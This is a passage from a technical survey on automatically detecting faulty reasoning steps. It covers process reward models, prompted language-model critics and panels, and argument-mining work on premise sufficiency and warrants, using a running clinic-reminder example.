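The remaining source of labels is another language model. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-32B check each solution 16 times and took a majority vote on every step. They then kept one check per solution, chosen at random from those that matched the majority on all steps. This gave about 63,000 training examples without human labels or reference answers.

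To test the labels, the researchers annotated 788 steps without seeing the model's labels. The majority vote matched their annotations on 89% of steps, and a single check matched on 76%. If the 16 checks made independent mistakes and each was right 76% of the time, the majority would be correct about 98% of the time. The shortfall suggests that the checks tend to go wrong on the same steps, which voting can't correct. If Qwen3-32B is prone to the post hoc fallacy, for example, it may approve S3 all 16 times.

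Rahman and colleagues trained two kinds of PRM from Qwen2.5-14B. One writes only a verdict on each step, and the other writes a critique first. The second kind is what most researchers mean by a generative PRM. According to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), such a model usually takes its score from the relative probabilities of "yes" and "no" after the critique. For S3, a good critique would include the objection that missed appointments might have fallen anyway. A reader can check that objection, whereas a bare score of 0.2 comes with no reasoning to check. The disadvantage is that writing a critique can take several times as much computation as writing the chain.

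These are the F1 scores on ProcessBench, multiplied by 100, for different training labels:

| Training labels | Verdicts only | Explanation first |
|---|---|---|
| One check per solution | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| One check with the reference answer | 66.4 | 63.2 |
| Majority vote on each step | 67.5 | 65.7 |

The PRM that explained first scored lower in every row than the verdict-only PRM, but it was better as a reward for training other models. The majority vote's lead over the reference answer is small, especially for the verdict-only PRM, and another training run could change it. Still, knowing the right answer didn't give better labels. Rahman and colleagues explain that a model with the reference answer tends to approve flawed steps when the final answer is right and reject sound ones when it is wrong, so its labels move closer to what rollouts measure. Human annotators could make the same mistake.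 Those who labelled PRM800K knew the final answers, and Zheng and colleagues gave their annotators full reference solutions because even doctoral students in mathematics hesitated without them.

### ProcessBench and PRMBench

ProcessBench has 3,400 solutions: 400 to grade-school problems and 1,000 from each of three harder sets. Zheng and colleagues' instructions describe four kinds of error:

- Mathematical: a wrong calculation, algebraic step or formula.
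- Logical: an invalid deduction or unwarranted assumption.
- Conceptual: a misunderstood idea or problem.
- Completeness: a missing condition or justification.

S3 would be a logical error, and a strict annotator could call S2 a completeness error. The annotators didn't record which kind of error they found, so a model could score well mostly by catching arithmetic mistakes.

The table below compares PRMs by the source of their labels. "Hardest" is Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level set, and the average covers all four sets:

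| PRM | Labels | Grade-school | Hardest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd 7B | Rollouts | 47.9 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Skywork 7B | Rollouts | 70.8 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | People | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| ScalePRM 14B | Model votes | 72.0 | 65.7 | 67.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Rollouts and model verdicts | 81.8 | 66.1 | 73.0 |

The second and third rows are the fairest comparison because both PRMs are built on Qwen2.5-Math. The PRM trained on rollout labels scores slightly higher on grade-school problems but less than half as high as the other on the hardest set. Zheng and colleagues argue that rollout labels are unreliable because they depend on which model writes the continuations, and because models often reach the right answer to hard problems through faulty steps. Part of the gap may also arise because the researchers chose Skywork's threshold to suit the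 grade-school problems.

Rahman and colleagues report beating existing open PRMs, but the best one they compare against scored 56.5 (third row). Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scores higher than ScalePRM with half the parameters, though it had the advantage of starting from a model specialised in mathematics. Its developers labelled steps using both rollouts and a stronger model's verdicts, and kept only the labels on which the two agreed. This is a reasonable remedy for cases like S3, which the rollouts label correct but a careful reader would object to. Even the 72-billion-parameter version, at 78.3, scores below o1-mini, a general reasoning model that reached 87.9 in December 2024 with only a prompt.

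PRMBench, the set of altered solutions on which You and colleagues tested ARES, has three groups of categories:

- Simplicity covers redundant steps and circular reasoning.
- Soundness covers false statements, contradictions between steps, rules applied where they don't hold, and errors stated with confidence.
- Sensitivity covers missing conditions and deceptively plausible errors, and also tests whether a PRM accepts several correct solutions to one problem.

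PRMScore, the benchmark's overall measure, averages the F1 for sound steps and the F1 for faulty ones. There are about six sound steps for every faulty one, so a PRM that approved everything would score about 46. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) report in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scores 65.5 overall. It scores between 66 and 79 on the soundness categories, 49 on redundancy, 55 on circular reasoning and 58 on missing conditions. The score on missing conditions is more worrying here than those on redundancy and circular reasoning, because a step that lacks a condition it needs is a non sequitur in the strict sense, while redundant and circular steps are not.

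### Overcredit bias

Agrawal and colleagues use the name "overcredit bias" for the tendency of PRMs to give high scores to plausible but wrong steps. They call such a step a false positive because the PRM has wrongly judged it correct. In a detector of faults, the same event is a miss. Their figures for PRMBench, with PRISM, their own PRM, in the last row, are:

| Model | Sound steps approved | Faulty steps caught | PRMScore |
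|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% | 65.5 |
| ThinkPRM-7B (generative) | 83.3% | 50.9% | 64.3 |
| GenPRM-7B (generative) | 52.3% | 73.9% | 50.5 |
| GPT-4o (prompted) | 82.9% | 58.2% | 66.8 |
| PRISM | 87.3% | 52.9% | 68.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B passes 69% of faulty steps. GenPRM has the opposite bias and rejects nearly half of the sound steps.

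The researchers blame the combination of unbalanced training data and cross-entropy loss. Suppose 73.1% of the steps in a PRM's training data are sound, as in PRM800K, and the PRM can't tell whether a particular step is sound. The score r that minimises its expected loss, −(0.731 log r + 0.269 log(1 − r)), is 0.731. With a threshold of 0.5, the PRM will therefore approve every step it is unsure about. This can't be the whole explanation for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, whose labels came from rollouts and a stronger model. Rollout labels may also add to the bias, because they mark steps like S3 as correct.

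#### The remedy

PRISM is Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B with further training on pairs of steps. Both steps in a pair continue the same partial chain, but one is right and the other wrong. If their scores are r⁺ and r⁻, the loss is

L = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Only the difference between the two steps' scores matters. After S2, for example, a pair might consist of "the reminders may have contributed to the fall" and S3. The researchers argue that best-of-N selection needs a ranking. If the sound step scores 0.85 and the faulty one 0.80, the choice is already correct, but cross-entropy would still penalize the 0.80 heavily. For someone who wants to find faulty steps, however, the 0.80 is a serious error, because a step with that score would normally pass.

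PRM800K supplied about 26,000 pairs. Agrawal and colleagues raised the total to about 220,000 by using later steps from the same chain as wrong continuations of an earlier point. In the clinic chain, S4 could serve as a wrong continuation straight after S2. This is a good way to teach what a non sequitur is, because S4 has no support until S3 is stated. But it also mislabels some good steps. S2 could serve as a wrong continuation straight after the premises, although P2 and P3 support it just as well without S1.

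Training starts with pairs that the PRM already separates by a wide margin, then moves on to closer ones. The researchers discard pairs in which the PRM scores the wrong step higher, because they find these too difficult to learn from reliably. This excludes many of the worst cases of overcredit from training.

#### What the remedy achieves

The share of faulty steps accepted fell from 69.3% to 47.1%, while the share of sound steps rejected rose from 4.3% to 12.7%. Ordinary cross-entropy training on a similar amount of data lowered the share of faulty steps accepted only to 67.0%, so adding data alone was not enough. Agrawal and colleagues also tried a range of thresholds and found that PRISM offered a better trade-off between the two kinds of error than the original PRM.

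Sound steps are far more common than faulty ones, so even the rise in rejected sound steps that the PRISM paper describes as marginal adds many false alarms. In a sample of 100 faulty steps and 610 sound ones, which matches PRMBench's proportions, the original PRM would catch 31 faulty steps and raise 26 false alarms, so about 54% of its flags would be right. PRISM would catch 53 and raise 77 false alarms, which lowers that share to about 41%. The F1 for faulty steps still improves, from about 0.39 to 0.46. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false alarm does.

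Three rounds of PRISM training did not improve the PRM's overall performance on ProcessBench. The PRM found the first error in slightly more of the faulty solutions but correctly passed fewer of the sound ones. On the MATH problems, for example, the rates were 72.6% instead of 67.0% for faulty solutions and 82.0% instead of 91.1% for sound ones. The paper's column names are inconsistent, but this reading of them fits the rest of its results. F1 rose by less than a point on grade-school problems, stayed level on MATH and fell by one to two points on the two hardest sets.

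The case for accepting more false alarms rests on a result about best-of-N selection. Suppose a share p of solutions are right, and the PRM simply accepts or rejects each one. It accepts a wrong solution with probability α and rejects a right one with probability β. With a very large N, the chance that the selected solution is right approaches

p(1 − β) / (p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α)

If α is 0, this limit equals 1 for any β below 1, so false alarms only increase the number of samples needed. If β is 0 and α is not, the limit stays below 1 however many samples the model draws. With p = 0.2 and α = 0.5, it is 33%. When α is above 0, false alarms lower the limit further, and raising β from 0 to 0.5 in the same example reduces it from 33% to 20%. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that misses cap success while false alarms only delay it, but their claim about false alarms holds only for a PRM with no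 misses.

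## Prompting language models to find the faulty step

A critic receives the problem, the chain and written instructions, and returns a verdict on each step, often with an explanation. Unlike a PRM, it is a general language model that needs no training on labelled steps. Its instructions can state a standard that a logic solver can't apply. For the clinic chain, a critic told to "flag a step if its premises leave a likely alternative open" should flag S3 but not "the reminders probably helped".

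The prompt writer has to decide whether the critic judges all the steps in one reply or one at a time, whether to give it a list of error types, and whether to show it a reference answer. These choices can change the critic's score as much as switching models can.

### BIG-Bench Mistake and what has changed

Early results were discouraging. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested five models on BIG-Bench Mistake, a set of 2,186 chains that Google's PaLM 2 wrote for five kinds of puzzle. Each model had to name the first faulty step or report that there was none. In one chain, PaLM 2 sorts four words alphabetically, drops "hypochlorite" partway through, and still puts it in the right place in the final answer.

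People without special expertise found these mistakes easily. On the four tasks that people labelled, their labels agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.98 or higher. GPT-4, the best of the models, got only 40% of chains right when asked to name the faulty step in a single reply. Asking it for a separate yes-or-no verdict on each step raised this to 53%, but having it reason before each verdict lowered it to 43%.

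Judging steps separately also caused more false alarms. Tyen and colleagues suggest that every extra call to the model is another chance to report a mistake that isn't there. These false alarms don't show in the overall scores because most of the chains were faulty. The effect of a prompt also varied by task. Having GPT-4 reason about each step, rather than give only a verdict, raised its accuracy from 65% to 91% on puzzles about tracking objects as people swap them, but lowered it from 68% to 10% on logical deduction.

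Models trained to reason at length before answering have since done much better. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, ran the test again with several of them, including OpenAI's o3. They compare o3 with GPT-4's single-reply scores. The middle column adds GPT-4's best result from any of the three prompts:

| Task | GPT-4, single reply | GPT-4, best prompt | o3 |
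|---|---|---|---|
| Closing brackets | 17% | 44% | 89% |
| Logical deduction | 41% | 68% | 83% |
| Arithmetic | 44% | 44% | 91% |
| Tracking objects | 62% | 91% | 92% |
| Sorting words | 35% | 44% | 64% |

Better prompts would have closed some of the gap with o3, and nearly all of it on tracking objects, but o3 is still far ahead on brackets and arithmetic. Training a model to reason seems to help more on some tasks than others. Of two versions of the open model Qwen3-30B, the one that reasons before answering scored 51% on sorting words and the other scored 3%, but both scored 76% on arithmetic.

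All five puzzles have explicit rules, so a careful reader can point to a mistake. S3 is harder because the critic has to judge how much evidence is enough.

### GRACE: checking steps against a text

*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) tests critics on reasoning about written passages. It calls a step faithful if every claim the step introduces is in the passages or follows from them. This definition combines groundedness with validity, so even a true fact makes a step unfaithful if it comes from outside the passages.

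Ten models wrote about 160,000 chains for questions from four datasets. MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA require facts from several Wikipedia passages, while ReClor and LogiQA come from exams in logical reasoning. The researchers didn't choose the error types in advance. They had Qwen3.5-27B criticise steps in its own words, grouped more than 30,000 criticisms into 138 clusters by similarity, and merged those by hand into eight types. Nearly all the errors on exam questions were failures of reasoning, and nearly all the errors on Wikipedia questions were failures to handle evidence, so the benchmark has two tracks:

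| Track | Error type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | Reversed Reasoning | A group must unite to influence laws; the step makes *inability* to unite the requirement |
| Inference | Wrong Argument Reading | An alliance fought Napoleon; the step makes him a member of it |
| Inference | Rule Violation | Berto may not go to Canada; the step sends him there |
| Inference | Overreaching Claim | "Almost all" genetic advances raise ethical dilemmas; the step says "every" |
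| Grounding | Groundedness Violation | No passage says where a film director died; the step infers Rome, partly because his film is Italian |
| Grounding | Contradiction | The French won a battle; the step says the Russians did |
| Grounding | Confusion | The step gives Finland the Dutch word for a type of college |
| Grounding | Evidence Neglect | A passage dates a building; the step says that none does |

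Overreaching Claim and Reversed Reasoning are the types closest to a non sequitur. S3 is an Overreaching Claim. It would be Reversed Reasoning to start from the fact that every clinic with a bonus used reminders and infer that every clinic with reminders earned a bonus. The step about the film director is also a non sequitur, although its type also includes claims that are simply made up.

The boundaries between types are not firm. When Gemma-4-31B criticised the same steps, Reversed Reasoning made up 13% of the inference errors it reported, compared with 26% of Qwen's. Overreaching Claim and Wrong Argument Reading accounted for most of the difference. Repeating the whole clustering process with Gemma still produced the same eight types.

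The choice of questions limits what GRACE can show about non sequiturs. Pham and colleagues filtered out questions that ask for a flaw in an argument, an unstated assumption, or evidence that would weaken a conclusion, because the passage alone doesn't determine their answers. This filter and a minimum length for LogiQA passages together removed 65% of ReClor and 52% of LogiQA. Many of the removed questions would have required the model to judge whether premises support a conclusion.

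#### The human labels

The researchers had three open models judge every chain and built the test set from chains on which the models disagreed. Two people independently labelled each of the 437 chains (2,044 steps), and a fifth annotator helped settle disagreements. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.82 on whether a step was faithful and 0.75 on the type of error. Agreement this high on disputed chains suggests that the models disagreed mostly because some of them were wrong, not because the cases were unclear. However, annotators could first reject chains they considered unsuitable.

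Because of this selection, the error rates in the test set don't represent ordinary chains. Annotators marked 44–49% of steps unfaithful on the Wikipedia questions and 29–31% on the exam questions. Among chains with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the right answer.

The strict standard also contributes to that last figure. One chain relies on Bromma being a district of Stockholm, which is true but not in the passages. Another, about a man who sold a bicycle with faulty brakes, first treats the sale as fraud. The next step corrects this, because fraud requires knowing about the defect and he didn't, and the model then chooses the right answer.

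#### How well critics did

Each critic received the passages, the question, the whole chain and the list of error types, and labelled every step in one reply. These are some of the F1 scores, multiplied by 100:

| Critic | Faithful or not | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 81.5 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5 | 58.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 77.5 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 75.7 | 47.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66.9 | 41.6 |
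| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.8 | 26.9 |

If the first column is the F1 for unfaithful steps, as is usual, flagging every step would score about 55, which is higher than Llama-3.1-8B's score. Gemini's lead over GPT-5.4 comes entirely from the exam questions, where it averaged 84 to GPT-5.4's 76. The comparison may be unfair to the Qwen3.5 and Gemma models, because the three judges came from those families. Whenever two judges disagree, at least one is wrong, so the test set contains disproportionately many steps that such models get wrong.

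Removing the list of error types lowered Gemma-4-31B's score from 77.5 to 68.8 and Qwen3.5-27B's from 74.6 to 68.7. The loss was larger on the inference track, about ten points for Gemma and nine for Qwen. A list may help a critic find errors it would otherwise miss. It also specifies what the annotators counted as errors, so part of the gain may come from matching their standard.

Judging one step at a time with the list lowered Gemma's score to 67.3 but raised Qwen's slightly to 75.6. The better prompt depends on the model, as with GPT-4 on the puzzles, so developers have to test both prompts on labelled examples.

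### Noticing a bad step and locating it

A critic that can recognise a bad step when someone points to it may still fail to find it in a chain. Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C²-Faith*, measure both abilities on the same 450 solutions from PRM800K, in which human annotators had approved every step. A language model rewrote one step in the middle of each solution so that it no longer followed, for example by changing "add 19x" to "subtract 19x".

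In the single-step test, the critic saw the chain up to the altered step and decided whether that step followed. In the whole-chain test, it saw everything and had to name the faulty step or report none. The researchers ran both tests on the unaltered solutions as well, to count false alarms:

| | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step: altered step caught | 83% | 95% | 92% |
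| Single step: false alarms | 11% | 30% | 10% |
| Whole chain: right step named | 58% | 56% | 68% |
| Whole chain: any step named | 89% | 88% | 94% |
| Whole chain: false alarms | 55% | 49% | 40% |

DeepSeek has the highest detection rate on single steps, partly because it flags so many steps, including 30% of the sound ones. In the whole-chain test, all three critics reported an error in 88–94% of the altered chains, but also in 40–55% of the sound ones.

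A critic has more chances to go wrong when it checks a whole chain. The median solution has 13 steps. If o4-mini judged each step separately and raised false alarms independently at its single-step rate of 10.4%, it would flag at least one step in about 76% of sound 13-step chains. When it read the whole chain at once, it raised fewer false alarms per step but still flagged 40% of sound solutions.

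When the critics named the wrong step, they tended to name an earlier one, which fits the idea that they stop at the first step that looks suspicious. Among altered chains in which a critic reported an error, the step it named was within two steps of the faulty one 76–81% of the time. A reviewer could therefore use a flag as a hint about where to look.

The altered steps that o4-mini wrongly accepted had fewer mathematical symbols than the ones it caught. Mittal and Arike suggest that symbols give a critic something definite to compare with earlier steps, whereas it can judge a step in plain language only by how plausible it sounds. If the same is true outside mathematics, critics would miss steps like S3, which has no symbols and sounds plausible.

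#### Missing steps and reference solutions

Mittal and Arike also deleted between 10% and 70% of the middle steps from each solution and asked critics to rate its completeness from 0 to 4. Even with 70% deleted, the critics' average ratings were between 2.9 and 3.3, evidently because they treated chains that read smoothly as complete.

The comparison ratings came from GPT-4.1 when it also saw the original solution and the deleted steps. At 70% deletion, its average rating was 2.2, compared with 2.95 when it saw only the shortened chain. A complete solution helps a critic notice what is missing, but these figures don't show which of GPT-4.1's ratings a person would prefer.

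A reference answer without a worked solution is less helpful, because Rahman and colleagues found that such an answer can lead a critic to judge the steps by whether it thinks the final answer is correct. A question such as whether the reminders caused the whole fall may have no reference solution.

### Long chains and hard proofs

On harder material, weak critics mostly fail by approving nearly every step. Pandit and colleagues tested 23 prompted critics on Hard2Verify, their set of olympiad-level solutions. From the strongest critic to the weakest, the share of faulty steps caught falls almost to zero, while the share of sound steps approved rises almost to 100%. Llama 3.3 70B scores 58.0 at finding the first error on ProcessBench and 2.5 on Hard2Verify.

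The researchers also examined cases where Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open critic, disagreed with the annotators. In these cases, it often accepted claims that lacked sufficient justification. In one solution, the model being checked proves an equation for a single input and then treats it as true for all inputs, which is the mathematical version of an Overreaching Claim. The critic approved the step without mentioning the generalisation.

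Asking for a label on every step raised the first-error scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, with GPT-5's rising from 69.7 to 75.7. It lowered o4-mini's score and Seed-OSS-36B's, which fell from 45.2 to 33.6, and several weaker critics also got worse. Pandit and colleagues suggest that labelling every step makes a model inspect each one more closely, which helps only if the model can judge the steps.

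Longer reasoning improved critics more reliably. When labelling every step, the open model gpt-oss-120b scored 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting and 74.6 at its highest. A majority vote among up to 16 quick attempts by the smaller gpt-oss-20b brought no meaningful gain.

Models may also be worse at finding errors in their own reasoning than in that of other models. He et al. found that DeepSeek-R1's F1 was 36% lower on its own chains than on those of other models. In tests by Pandit et al., Gemini 2.5 Pro caught fewer errors in its own solutions than in those of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4. But GPT-5 also had the most trouble with Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's errors may have been subtler.

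DeltaBench, a benchmark that He and colleagues published in February 2025, has 1,236 long chains on mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning, averaging about 4,400 tokens. The best critic at the time, GPT-4 Turbo, had an F1 of 40.8. Critics' scores fell as chains got longer, and most critics were better at recognising calculation errors than errors of strategy.

Progress since then looks slow. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports 47.2 for GPT-5.4 on the same measure. The scoring rules may lower the scores, because they count sections that annotators marked as useless as well as those marked as wrong. But they also ignore any flag after the last marked section, which favours the critic. When Wang and colleagues counted those flags too, only 17% of GPT-5.4's flags were right. Some of the other 83% may be propagated errors, because the prompt told the critic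 to flag every step that builds on a mistake, and DeltaBench's annotators did not always mark those steps.

### Combining several critics

Wang and colleagues replace the single critic with a panel of language models. Each member works alone and lists the defects it finds, with step numbers, quotations from the chain and a severity rating. Members are prompted to drop any criticism that could apply to a different problem. In the main version, the members then argue in turns under a moderator, another language model that is given only their discussion, not the problem or the chain.

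The researchers compared this deliberation with two simpler rules. A majority vote flags a step if more than half the members flagged it, and the union flags a step if any member did. The scores below are for labelling every step in Hard2Verify:

| Panel | Best member | Majority | Union | Deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and three others | 83.9 | 75.0 | 81.5 | 84.4 |
| The same without GPT-5.4 | 73.7 | 70.5 | 82.0 | 81.7 |
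| Five smaller open models | 65.4 | 54.9 | 79.4 | 80.8 |
| Three copies of gpt-oss-120b | 69.3 | 67.4 | 80.2 | 82.3 |

In every panel, majority voting does worse than the best single critic. Most of these critics miss many faulty steps but raise few false alarms, so requiring several of them to flag the same step discards correct flags. The union keeps those flags and provides most of the benefit of having a panel. Deliberation improves on the union by at most three points here, and with only 200 solutions, much of that could be chance. It does merge overlapping complaints into a single list, which is easier to use.

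A panel barely improves on its best critic when that critic is much better than the others, as the first row shows. But a panel of three copies of a cheap open model nearly matched GPT-5.4. Running it with deliberation on all 200 solutions cost about $12, compared with $79 for a single pass by Opus 4.6, which scored lower.

The panel's explanations also seem useful. In a separate test, a model retried problems from the 2026 AIME after a panel had flagged its first attempts. It got 71% right when told only which steps were faulty, and 76% when also told what was wrong and how serious it was. Tyen and colleagues had similarly found in 2023 that models were much better at correcting errors than at finding them.

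### What agreement between critics shows

If several critics flag the same step, it is probably faulty. In the panel with GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, 86% of the steps that a majority flagged were faulty according to the human labels, compared with 72% of those that at least one member flagged.

Agreement that a step is sound is less reassuring. The reported precision and recall imply that all five critics accepted about 900 of the 1,860 steps, and that about 90 of those were faulty. Given the critics' individual miss rates, all five would have missed only about four faulty steps if their errors had been independent.

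The critics tested in C²-Faith also often miss the same errors. Of the 36 altered steps that o4-mini accepted, at least one of the other two critics also accepted 32. If their misses were unrelated, that number would be about eight. Mittal and Arike nevertheless describe the critics' failures as complementary and suggest that combining the critics could push detection above 98%. Flagging every step that any of the three rejects would also include all their false alarms, including DeepSeek's 30%.

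Some of this overlap arises because certain errors are hard for anyone to see, and a few human labels may be wrong. Critics can also miss the same errors because they learned from similar text or received the same instructions. A panel of different models can then approve S3 unanimously, just as repeated checks by one model can. Adding more critics that miss the same errors makes the verdict look more reliable without adding evidence.

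This matters when developers use agreement as a substitute for human labels. Pham and colleagues built GRACE's training set of 6,915 chains mainly from steps on which their three judges agreed, and two of those judges are Qwen3.5 models. Fine-tuning on this set raised the small model Qwen3-8B from 49.6 to 71.2 on the human-labelled test, so the labels are informative. But any kind of non sequitur that all three judges accept would enter the training set labelled as sound. The test set is poorly suited to revealing such cases because the researchers built it from chains on which the judges disagreed.

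## Argument mining and the search for missing premises

S2 and S3 in the clinic chain each depend on an unstated premise. S2's premise, that the clinic belongs to the network, is easy to believe and check. S3's premise is a much bigger assumption. To tell such gaps apart, a detector has to identify the missing premise and then decide whether to accept it. Researchers in argument mining, the automatic extraction of arguments from ordinary prose, have studied this problem in student essays, online debates and news comments.

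### From prose to a graph

A full argument-mining system has four stages:

1. Separate passages that argue for something from those that only describe or narrate.
2. Mark the claims and premises in them.
3. Link each premise to the claim it supports or attacks.
4. Judge the quality of the resulting arguments.

The first three stages produce a graph like the premise graphs described earlier, but with attacks as well as support. A rebuttal attacks a claim, while an undercut attacks the link between a premise and a claim, as most objections to non sequiturs do. "The records show no fall at all" rebuts S1. "February may just have been a bad month" undercuts the link from P1 and P2 to S3. It disputes neither premise, and S3 could still be true, but the premises no longer give much reason to believe it.

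Many systems stop after the third stage. In *Recognizing Insufficiently Supported Arguments in Argumentative Essays*, Stab and Gurevych (2017) point out that such systems can't help students much because they don't find an argument's weak points. A support link means only that the writer offered one statement as a reason for another.

### Warrants

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin used the term "warrant" for the general rule that justifies a step from a reason to a claim. "It's raining, so take an umbrella" relies on a warrant such as "it is bad to get wet", which hardly anyone would state.

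The warrant for S2 is already stated in P3, the rule that a clinic in the network earns a bonus if it cuts missed appointments by at least 10%. The chain omits only the factual premise that the rule applies to this clinic. S3 depends on the assumption that nothing else changed in those months that could have affected missed appointments. Strictly, that assumption is also a factual premise, and the warrant is the rule that if only one relevant thing changed, it caused the whole effect.

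Theorists disagree about whether one can tell warrants and premises apart in practice. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2017) uses "warrant" for any single unstated piece of information that connects a reason to a claim. In that looser sense, S2's warrant is "the clinic belongs to the network" and S3's is "nothing else changed". A list of member clinics would be enough to check S2's warrant, but checking S3's would require information about opening hours, illness, staffing and anything else that affects attendance.

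### Classifying support as sufficient or insufficient

Stab and Gurevych trained software to judge whether an argument's premises are enough to support its claim, which is close to detecting non sequiturs. They treated each body paragraph of 402 student essays as one argument, which gave 1,029 arguments averaging about four and a half sentences. Annotators applied Johnson and Blair's sufficiency criterion and marked 34% of the arguments insufficient. In one of these, the writer claims that tourism harms natural habitats in the countries people visit, but cites only damage to the Great Barrier Reef as evidence.

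Three annotators independently labelled 433 of the arguments. They agreed 91% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.77. Many disagreements arose from the wording of the claim. One essay's claim was that watching too much television "can" harm communication skills. A single good example is enough to support that, but annotators tended to overlook the "can" and mark such arguments insufficient. Vague quantities such as "many" also caused disagreements.

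The best classifier was a convolutional neural network, which learns to recognise short patterns of words. It was right 84% of the time, compared with 91% for people and 66% for a program that called every argument sufficient. The network found 78% of the insufficient arguments, and 76% of the arguments it flagged were insufficient.

Much of this performance may come from vocabulary. A simpler classifier given only the common words that appeared in each paragraph reached 79%. The most informative words included "example", "instance", "my" and "friend", probably because students often generalise from a single case or a personal experience. These words are useful clues in student essays, but a classifier can use them without comparing the premises with the claim. The neural network wrongly flagged 41 sufficient arguments in every repetition of the experiment, and 35 of them contained an example.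 S3 contains no anecdote and none of these words, so the network might well miss it.

The researchers also had two annotators label 100 arguments for relevance and acceptability. Kappa was only 0.44 for relevance and 0.26 for acceptability, too low to build a reliable dataset. The scores may have been low partly because these faults were rarer, since kappa tends to be low when one label dominates.

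*Assessing the Sufficiency of Arguments through Conclusion Generation* (2021) uses the same essays but removes the conclusion and has a model generate one from the premises. The generated conclusion then helps in judging whether the premises were sufficient. But a conclusion can be easy to guess without being well supported. For example, many people given P1 and P2 would write something like S3.

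### Scoring relevance and sufficiency

Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, brought many theories of argument quality together into one scheme with 15 dimensions. The scheme divides overall quality into cogency (is the logic good?), effectiveness (does it persuade?) and reasonableness (does it help to resolve the issue?). Four of the more specific dimensions concern relevance and sufficiency:

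| Dimension | What it requires | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Local relevance | A premise counts for or against the conclusion | 0.47 |
| Local sufficiency | The premises together make it rational to draw the conclusion | 0.44 |
| Global relevance | The argumentation helps to resolve the issue | 0.42 |
| Global sufficiency | The argumentation answers the objections one could expect | 0.27 |

Three annotators scored 304 posts from debate websites on every dimension, using a scale of 1 to 3. The last column gives Krippendorff's alpha for whichever two annotators agreed most. All three gave the same score for local sufficiency on only 37% of posts. Agreement was higher in Stab and Gurevych's study, but their annotators made a single yes-or-no decision about student essays, which may be easier.

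S3 fails local sufficiency. The obvious repair is to answer the objection that appointments might have improved anyway, for example by showing that similar clinics without reminders had no such fall. Answering objections belongs to global sufficiency under this scheme, but local and global sufficiency are hard to separate for causal claims, because the evidence isn't sufficient until it deals with the likely alternatives. The annotators' scores for the two had a correlation of 0.74.

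Local sufficiency also correlated with effectiveness, at 0.73. Good reasoning may simply be more persuasive, but the annotators may also have let their general impression of a post affect all its scores. In the second case, a detector trained on these scores would be more likely to miss a non sequitur if it was well written.

### Choosing the right warrant

Habernal and colleagues designed a test in which a system is given a reason, a claim and two warrants, and has to pick the warrant that connects the reason to the claim. They built it from readers' comments on debates in the *New York Times*. One commenter argued that declawing cats should be illegal because cats need their claws for defence and instinct. Crowd workers first wrote an alternative warrant that would lead from the same reason to the opposite claim, such as "most house cats don't face enemies". They then changed it as little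 as possible to make it support the original claim, producing "most house cats face enemies".

The researchers made 1,970 of these items. On a sample of 100, people averaged 80% accuracy, and those with extensive training in reasoning, logic or argumentation averaged 91%. The best system reached 56%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Two years later, BERT reached 77%, which seemed close to human performance. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, doubted that it understood the arguments and trained it on the warrants alone, without the reason or the claim. It still reached 71%, even though choosing the right warrant should require seeing the argument. One cue in the warrants was the word "not". In 64% of items, only one of the two warrants contained it, and that warrant was correct 61% of the time.

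They then removed these cues by adding a copy of each item with its claim negated. This makes the other warrant the right answer, so each word in the warrants appears equally often in right and wrong answers. BERT's best score on this version was 53%, and its average was 50%. The cause is much the same as for the NLI models that could guess a label from the hypothesis alone. Newer models may do much better, but only the balanced version would show whether they use the argument.

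Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a system can detect non sequiturs, because the correct answer is the warrant the argument needs, whether or not that warrant is true. In one item, the claim is that marijuana is not a gateway drug, and the reason is that milk isn't one even though most people drink it as children. The correct warrant is "milk is similar to marijuana", which Habernal and colleagues themselves call a false analogy. For S3, the correct answer would likewise be "nothing else changed" rather than "the clinic also extended its opening hours", even if the clinic did extend its hours.

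The method for writing the items may be more useful to a detector than the task itself. If a step's warrant has an equally plausible opposite, the step depends on something the writer hasn't established. Habernal and colleagues note that the alternative warrant about house cats reveals a weakness in the original argument, since one can now ask whether house cats face enemies.

### Having a language model write the premise

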